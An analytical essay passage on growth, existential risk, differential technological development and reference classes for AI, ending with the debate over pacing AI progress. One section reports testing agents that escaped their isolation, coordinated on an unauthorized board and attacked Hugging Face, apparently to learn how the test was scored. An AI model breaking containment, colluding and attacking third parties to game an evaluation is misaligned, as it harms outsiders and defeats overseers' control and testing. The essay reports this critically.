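Step risk, the danger that comes with each new technology, weakens the case for speed. In what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the "Russian roulette" model of the economist Charles Jones, each technology has a small chance of killing everyone. Ten technologies with a risk of 2.5 percent each leave a 78 percent chance of survival, whether people develop them in ten years or a hundred. Speed could also make each step more dangerous, since people would have less time to learn from one before taking the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this in a later version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's business essay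 *Strategy* (2026), where they say that faster growth increases step risk if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the yearly hazard.

Suppose a dangerous stage takes 100 years at the present speed of progress, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year. Suppose also that its total step risk doubles whenever the speed doubles.

| Speed | Years in the dangerous stage | State risk | Step risk | Total |
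|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 200 | 20% | 1.25% | 21.25% |
| Present speed | 100 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Twice the present speed | 50 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Four times the present speed | 25 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

(Adding the yearly risks like this slightly overstates the probabilities.) In this example, the safest speed is twice the present one, but if the step risk were four times as large, the present speed would be safest. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is an argument against stagnation, but showing that we should go faster than we do now would also require knowing how much of the danger is step risk, which nobody has measured.

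### Will richer people buy more safety?

The argument so far doesn't explain why the hazard rate would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main explanation is that people will give up a larger share of their income for safety as they get richer. On Clancy's scale, a year of life is worth 2 units at today's income and 4.3 at ten times that income, but giving up 1 percent of income lowers the value of a year by 0.01 units in both cases. People with ten times the income would therefore give up more than twice as large a share of it for the same reduction in risk.

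In their model, *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of its potential that society uses, and consumption is *A* times *x*. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. If α = 1, β = 2 and *A* quadruples, the hazard rate also quadruples if society keeps using all of the technology's potential. If society uses half, consumption still doubles and the hazard rate stays the same. If it uses a quarter, consumption doesn't change and the hazard rate falls by three-quarters.

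Danger rises at first because poor societies use nearly every technology they have, but it eventually falls as societies grow richer and hold more back. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth brings the safer period closer, and the prospect of a better future gives people more reason to be careful now.

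The result requires β to be larger than α, meaning that holding back lowers the danger faster than new technology raises it. It also assumes that extra consumption matters much less to people as they grow richer, and that a planner chooses *x* for the whole world. The last assumption is the least realistic. In an online discussion of an early version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that fear of conquest can lead states to develop dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The nuclear arms race supports this, since the United States built tens of thousands of warheads while it was the richest country in the world.

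Aschenbrenner presented that early version in *Existential Risk and Growth*. He found that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the worst risks are likely to come from new technology, not consumption. The later model makes the hazard rate depend on technology, and its authors believe it survives his criticism. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a future without such restraint, in which advanced AI has fixed values and never accounts for the danger that growth creates. The yearly risk of extinction then keeps rising as consumption grows.

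In Jones's models, people's own preferences lead them to give up growth for a better chance of survival. Suppose each invention permanently raises everyone's income by 10 percent but has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. On Clancy's scale, the extra income is worth about 0.095 units a year. A year of life at today's income is worth 2 units, so the risk amounts to an expected loss of 0.04 units a year, and people who judged each invention separately would accept it. They would keep accepting inventions until they were about 15 times as rich as people are today, when a year of life would be worth 4.7 units and the expected loss would match the gain. By then they would have accepted nearly 30 inventions and a 44 percent cumulative chance of extinction. Someone who also counted future generations would have stopped much earlier, perhaps before the first invention.

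Jones finds signs of a shift towards safety in the growing share of research and spending that goes to health. This is weak evidence about extinction, though, because people who pay for a hospital bed get the benefit themselves, while protection against extinction also benefits people who refuse to pay.

Protection also has to keep up with the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast other technology advances. The hazard rate at time *t* is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the hazard rate adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of lasting survival is 14 percent. If technology grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, while safety stays on the same schedule, the total is infinite and the chance of lasting survival is zero.

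Delay can reduce risk if people use the time to learn how to protect themselves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for AI. Slowing down by itself adds state risk and doesn't change step risk, so delay helps only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, for example, researchers would develop vaccines, sensors and protective equipment first and put off anything that makes biological weapons easier to build.

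Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a defensive version in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He favours rapid progress in technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone else power over them, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Bostrom's original list of protective technologies included surveillance, but Buterin wants defences that don't depend on a powerful central authority, partly because he considers such an authority dangerous in itself.

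Clancy's model shows why the order in which technologies arrive could matter more than the speed of progress. He assumes that the time of perils ends only when the world is transformed, which has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, so the period lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year sooner adds about 2 percent to the total danger. A programme that speeds up all of science by a year would therefore have to make each dangerous year at least 2 percent safer to leave the total risk of extinction unchanged. Clancy estimates that a year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only 0.26 percent. If it lowered the risk from engineered viruses by the same proportion, general progress would fall well short of the required 2 percent, but a programme aimed at vaccines and early detection might reach it.

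Von Neumann's doubt about separating useful from harmful techniques applies here. He noted that even military secrecy in science lasted perhaps five years. Clancy answers that a few years could be very valuable now, because powerful AI might arrive within that time and help with defence. More generally, the proposal only requires people to delay a dangerous technology until the defence is ready, not to suppress it forever.

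Ord points out that if progress as a whole does harm but its protective part does good, the rest must be more harmful than progress as a whole. A person who reasons this way should want to delay some research as well as fund vaccines. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this dismisses bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have prevented or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop.

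### Which technologies protect people?

Nielsen raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can tell in advance which technologies are protective. Missiles that can survive an attack and strike back are weapons of mass destruction, but they are meant to deter attacks. Many analysts thought President Reagan's proposed missile shield could make a nuclear war more likely, even though a shield sounds purely defensive, because a country that expected to survive retaliation would be less deterred from striking first.

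Even vaccines can help an attacker by protecting him from the disease he spreads, though Nielsen thinks they are protective on balance. Geoengineering could limit global warming or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Devices that connect brains to computers might strengthen people's thinking or give companies and governments influence over it. Nielsen says well-informed people often find the answer obvious in such cases but give opposite answers.

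In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a technology especially worth promoting, because it could help people deal with dangerous nanotechnology. In 2024, Nielsen suspected that few people would still consider work on it protective, although he found it plausible that such systems will turn out to be essential for defence. He suggests that whether people call a technology protective may depend on which danger they happen to be worrying about.

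Technologies that seem clearly protective can also cause harm. Nielsen gives flame-retardant building materials as an obvious example of a protective technology, but asbestos was one of those materials for much of the 20th century. Chlorofluorocarbons made kitchens safer by replacing the toxic ammonia in refrigerators, but they damaged the ozone layer. Both materials gave real protection while creating a different kind of danger, so an evaluator who checked only whether they reduced fires or poisonings would have approved them.

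The distinction is still useful despite these examples, because some technologies give very little to anyone who wants to do harm. Better ventilation slows the spread of a virus, whoever released it, and doesn't help an attacker much, whereas a missile shield lets its owner attack others with less fear of retaliation. Asking what a hostile person or state would gain from a defence removes some of the ambiguity. It won't identify side effects like those of asbestos, which is one reason to follow Nielsen's advice and have independent groups keep reassessing each line of work.

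Even if we had a workable list of protective technologies, someone would have to pay for them. Nielsen argues that markets improve safety when the customer faces an obvious and immediate danger. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse with slow, widespread harms like those of leaded petrol. Passengers can refuse to fly on a dangerous aircraft, but nobody can pay to reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic just for their own family. Companies have little reason to develop such protection before the danger arrives unless governments or charities pay for it.

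## What the history of technology implies about advanced AI

Whether to fund protection against AI, or to slow AI down until the protection is ready, depends on how AI is likely to turn out. Many people reason from history that technology has been good and AI is a technology, so AI will probably be good.

Arguments of this form are often reasonable. If most buses in a city run on time, the next one probably will too. But a passenger who hears that the road has flooded should change that estimate, however good the record. Similarly, we can use the history of technology to make a first estimate of AI's net effect, but we should then adjust it for what we know about AI itself.

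The conclusion is also weaker than it seems, because a technology that will probably do good can still be a bad bet if the possible harm is large enough. One participant in an online debate about this argument, for example, put the chance of a good outcome above 80 percent and still called the risk unacceptably high.

### Is technology one kind of thing?

A "bucket error" is the mistake of treating several different things as one. Anna Salamon, who coined the term, gave the example of a girl who tearfully denies misspelling a word because she thinks that someone who misspells words can't be a writer.

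A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that both optimists and pessimists are wrong to judge a new technology by the record of technology as a whole. Ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors for people with diabetes have so little in common that knowing something is a technology hardly helps predict whether it will be good. Optimists also tend to leave nuclear and chemical weapons off their lists of successes. The writer thinks that technology overall has done more good than harm, but denies that we can infer much about AI from this, since AI might equally belong with weapons or, if it becomes generally capable, count as an "alien mind".

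One commenter replied that nobody can yet know which narrower group advanced AI belongs to, so we should use the broadest group, which also has the most examples. But a larger sample doesn't help if its members are too different from the case in question. For example, an insurer might know from a million buildings that 0.1 percent burn down each year, and that three out of 60 fireworks factories burned down last year. The second rate, 5 percent, is a rough estimate, but an insurer who used the first to set premiums for fireworks factories would charge far too little to cover their claims.

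The same commenter compared AI to a bone marrow transplant that kills two-thirds of patients but is still worth having because everyone who refuses it dies. That reasoning depends on how likely death is without the transplant. A healthy person should refuse it, and humanity isn't certain to die out if it develops AI more slowly or not at all.

Another commenter defended "technology is good" as a rule of thumb that, like "lying is bad", strong evidence can override. This is sensible, but it means the case for optimism must still hold after a closer look at AI and at the past cases that most resemble it.

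### Three reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases that people use to estimate how a new case will turn out. AI has at least three possible reference classes.

| Reference class | Number of past cases | Usual result | Main reason to doubt that AI belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inventions | Millions | A small net gain | AI has uses in nearly every kind of work |
| Economy-wide revolutions | Perhaps five | A large gain in the long run, sometimes after a costly start | Earlier machines did not make plans and carry them out |
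| Arrival of a more capable kind of agent | A few, none involving machines | The more capable side gains control | People design and train AI |

The case for treating AI as an ordinary invention is that much of it is not new. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to the long histories of automated planning, machines that learn from feedback and software that people can copy, and argues that the claim that AI is unlike every earlier technology is hard to sustain. According to the paper, developers can now reuse one trained model more widely and connect it to other tools more easily. This suggests larger spikes in both directions. A fault in one factory's boiler harms the people nearby, but a fault or an improvement in a model that thousands of companies rely on could appear in all their products at once.

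*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes a model from the system around it. A language model only produces outputs. It becomes an agent when developers add a way for it to choose and carry out actions, and its power depends on the permissions and resources they give it. The right reference class for a model may therefore depend on how people use it. A model that drafts letters resembles an ordinary office tool, but the same model is harder to compare with any earlier invention if it controls a company's servers.

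### AI as another electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for the second class in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its effects will take decades to spread through society. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

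Narayanan described four stages in an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?* Researchers improve what a technology can do, companies turn it into products, early users work out what the products are good for, and finally whole industries and sometimes laws adapt. Factories gained little when they first adopted electricity. The large gains came once owners realized they could power many small machines separately and put each one where it was needed.

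The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam also did little for productivity before 1830, because the industries that used it were a small part of the economy. Information technology raised productivity faster than steam had. AI could raise it faster still, especially if it also speeds up invention, which the IMF thinks is likely.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to AI from use of it. Hundreds of millions of people can get a new model the day a company releases it. Yet almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Both figures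 are old by AI standards, but they show how far use can lag behind access.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, and they think this will give society many chances to intervene, because AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They also think that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the prediction of slow spread and the claim that such control is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor note that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. A slow spread through the economy would delay most job losses, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a system that did serious damage inside a laboratory.

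### How bad was normal?

Even if AI is a normal technology on the scale of farming or industry, its arrival may be painful. The writer who argued that farming and industry harmed most people at first applies the same pattern to AI. On this view, the early benefits of AI are weak evidence that it will go well, since farming and industry also began with benefits.

The writer offers odds of 2:1 that there will be widespread agreement that AI was clearly doing more harm than good for some period. These odds apply only if people have built AI far more capable than humans by 2040 and transhumanists (people who favour using technology to transform human life) agree the result is at least moderately good, so they don't measure how likely a good future is. Someone who gives these conditions a 50 percent chance of being met should put about 33 percent on a good future that follows a clearly harmful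 period and 17 percent on a good future without one. The remaining 50 percent covers all other outcomes, including extinction and a decision not to build such AI.

The writer extends the sequence of harmful periods, from 10,000 years for farming to 100 for industry, to suggest that the one for AI might be very short but terrible. Two cases can't establish a trend. If each period is a hundredth as long as the last, the next one lasts a year, but if each is the square root of the last, it lasts ten years, and both rules fit the two cases. The bones of early farmers and the wages of British workers also support a weaker claim than the writer's, that the transitions severely harmed some groups but less clearly harmed the majority. I would therefore put less weight on the 2:1 odds than on the warning behind them, that a good outcome in 2040 could still follow several very bad years.

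### The arrival of a more capable agent

Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons between AI and a separate species. Others think this is the closest comparison available, because earlier technologies, such as ploughs and power stations, never pursued goals.

In past cases, the less capable side has fared badly. Neanderthals disappeared from Europe within several thousand years of the arrival of modern humans, although some of their genes survive in people today. Many large mammals died out as humans spread across the world. Chickens became far more numerous, but the people who eat them control how they live. When humans wiped out animals, they were usually seeking food or land rather than trying to exterminate them, and the animals could not stop them.

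There is good reason to doubt the comparison with mammoths, because people design AI systems, test them, and decide how many to make, while mammoths had no such control over humans. People can also use some AI systems to monitor others. But these advantages help only if developers can tell what a system will do before they give it power.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares predictions of extinction with the record of 2023 to 2025, concludes that they remain speculative, and considers them a distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. Nobody has demonstrated that AI will cause extinction, but we shouldn't require a demonstration, since it would come too late. As part of his case, he argues that a financial bubble with lagging revenues had inflated these fears. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has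 had two profitable quarters in a row, though a company's profits are hardly evidence about extinction either way.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests testing whether AI is still following a normal course by checking whether simple formulas still predict how well new models perform. The test is easy to apply but measures the wrong thing, because performance can improve predictably and still lead to disaster, just as a reservoir can rise a centimetre a day until it overflows the dam.

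A forecaster can divide the weight among several classes. Suppose someone puts 50 percent on ordinary inventions, with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe; 40 percent on economy-wide revolutions, with a 1 percent chance; and 10 percent on more capable agents, with a 30 percent chance. The overall chance is 0.05 + 0.4 + 3, or 3.45 percent, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the class with the smallest weight. Evidence that AI doesn't belong in that class would therefore lower the total far more than adding another thousand successful inventions to the first.

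### Where optimists and pessimists part

The choice of reference class is also central to what people argue about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied what guests said about AI's risks and effects in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. Language models broke the statements down into 1,943 conclusions and their premises, including unstated ones. They labelled each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

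The models then paired each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82 percent had incompatible conclusions. Koçak and colleagues searched these pairs for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. For comparison, they calculated what share of the disagreements each kind of premise would account for if people disagreed about every kind equally often. They did the same for arguments about jobs.

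| Kind of premise | Extinction: root disagreements | Extinction: expected | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly agreed about what AI can do now and that extinction would be terrible, but they disagreed about what will happen and why. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argued that throughout history people have found countermeasures to each technological breakthrough. In a separate episode, Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist about controlling AI, in effect countered that there is no second chance after extinction. On jobs, optimists said that new work has always replaced the old, and some pessimists answered that this pattern will break because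 AI can do mental work too.

These results describe the guests of one podcast, many of them technologists, who may share more values than the public does. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had extracted 200 arguments correctly and had no reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly. Still, people who disagree about technology's past record often differ over how much animals or future generations count, whereas people who disagree about AI seem to differ mainly over how the world works, which evidence can in principle settle.

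### Predictions and results so far

If the simple optimistic argument is right, AI's benefits will clearly exceed its harms, and people will correct the harms as they arise. Narayanan and Kapoor predict large effects in both directions over decades, with harms such as inequality that resemble those of earlier technologies. If AI follows the pattern of farming and industry, early gains should give way to a period of clear harm. If AI is a new kind of agent, the outcome depends on whether people can control it or give it suitable goals, and failure could be permanent.

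The spike view predicts that AI will bring larger gains and larger harms than most earlier technologies, but not whether the gains will outweigh the harms. That depends on how much larger each one gets, which can't be determined from the record of past technologies. In the toy ledger, the largest gain was +100 and the largest harm was −90. If AI makes both ten times larger, they add up to +100. If it makes the gain ten times larger and the harm twelve times larger, they add up to −80.

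The clearest candidate for a very large gain is in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 that an unreleased model had written. A month earlier, OpenAI had claimed to have used the same model to solve a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but the collection lacked independent verification, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof passes the computer check, an expert needs to confirm that it proves the intended result. If most of the results hold up, they are an extraordinary amount of new mathematics, though their value to people outside the field may take decades to appear.

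Results in software fit the idea of slow diffusion better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code may never have been the main obstacle to making software that people want, or the releases may come later.

The most alarming example of harm is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test was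 scored.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so the harm hardly compares with that of leaded petrol. The incident matters because the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task during testing, before any customer had the product. This counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by giving them tools and inadequate barriers, and that better barriers would have stopped them. That may be true, but it means society has to intervene earlier, in the laboratory, where outsiders have little influence.

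Early signs also suggest that the transition to AI is hurting some workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their report begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the gap doesn't mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs. Employers may have hired fewer beginners, for reasons that could include interest rates as well as AI. If AI is the cause, the losses so far fall on a fairly narrow group, as they did when machines replaced handloom weavers.

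One feared harm, that AI would help novices do laboratory biology, did not clearly appear in a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without help from AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a reduction to more than a doubling. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar one with the much more capable models of 2026.

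The measured gains and harms from AI so far are mostly of ordinary size. The exceptions are a possible leap in mathematics and an attack that did little damage. This is roughly what one would expect at this stage if AI were comparable to electricity, but also what one would expect in the early years of a much larger spike.

### Is AI starting to improve itself?

Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk, that his framework is correct unless and until there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. The guide to normal technology makes a similar admission but argues that self-improvement wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

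Whether AI self-improvement keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the next advance takes 12 months and each advance doubles the speed of research. If every advance also needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the waits are 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. The waits never add up to more than four years, however many advances there are, so AI would improve faster and faster until it met some physical or practical limit. But if every advance needs three times as much research as the one before, the waits grow to 18 and then 27 months, and AI would still improve itself but more and more slowly.

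*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reviews the evidence for and against an intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that research brings diminishing returns, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. METR later studied Anthropic from the inside and found faster progress. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

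If that guess is right, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20 percent without AI's help. Sceptics note that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. A single doubling also isn't enough to distinguish the two cases in the example, because research speeds up in both at first. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the next doubling takes more or less time than this one did.

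### The dispute over pacing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the historical argument to AI's benefits but not to its risks. He says that AI can be the latest in "a long line of technological miracles" and could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He bases his view of the risks on how AI works and what it has recently done, citing the start of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

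He therefore proposes slowing AI progress without halting it. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down because models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, but he thinks this is no longer true.

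Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorses the whole plan. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hinder Chinese AI. As with the hens' cages and the arms race, neither side wants to hold back alone.

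Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but asks why the companies in the race should set its speed. Anthropic was leading and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote, so a slowdown might have protected its position. That is a good reason to prefer public rules to private agreements, but it doesn't make Amodei's proposal wrong.

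Amodei himself moved towards public rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers AI's risk directly from a reference class. But historically, people have usually chosen against caution when it costs them money. Companies sold leaded petrol, for example, for decades after the first warnings.

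Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. He supports much of the proposed law but thinks Anthropic's precautions fall far short of what is needed, and that Anthropic pushes other companies to race by racing to stay ahead. If he is right that nobody knows how to control much more capable AI, careful management can't reduce the danger enough, and the case for going slower is stronger than Amodei admits.

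### What would delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Many people would die in the same way if AI's medical benefits were delayed. *Iron Makes Iron* warns that fear of AI self-improvement could lead to policies that ban progress in areas such as biomedicine and ignore the harm to economic growth. It accepts that people must stay in control of AI development, but points out that researchers have long used AI to improve AI.

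About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI will eventually prevent a third of these deaths, and that slowing down its development postpones this by a year. The delay then leads to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI might also kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay prevents more deaths on average than it causes as long as it lowers that risk by more than about 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1 percent should therefore reject the delay, because even removing all of the risk wouldn't be enough, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept the delay if it removes a fortieth of the risk.

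The threshold would be lower if the calculation counted years of life rather than lives, since most people who die of disease are old. It would also be lower if future generations were counted, because extinction would then be a greater loss. The delay might also cause fewer deaths than estimated, because medical researchers could keep using existing models. But a slowdown in only some countries might just let others catch up, which would postpone the benefits without reducing the danger. Ord's argument that progress may bring humanity's end closer supports a delay only if the delay postpones that end or makes a disaster less likely.

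Much of the dispute over pacing therefore depends on the choice of reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and they prefer resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harms and recover from them. Resilience is the right approach to job losses and most accidents, but it fails against a harm that leaves nobody to recover. The two sides disagree about whether AI could cause such a harm.

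Some measures make sense on either view. Placing outside evaluators in AI companies would do little harm if AI resembles electricity, and could give early warning if it doesn't. Limiting the pace of AI development is harder because someone has to measure that pace. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, though he still preferred pacing development to pausing it. METR had to work inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was moving, and readers of its public report can't check the estimate.
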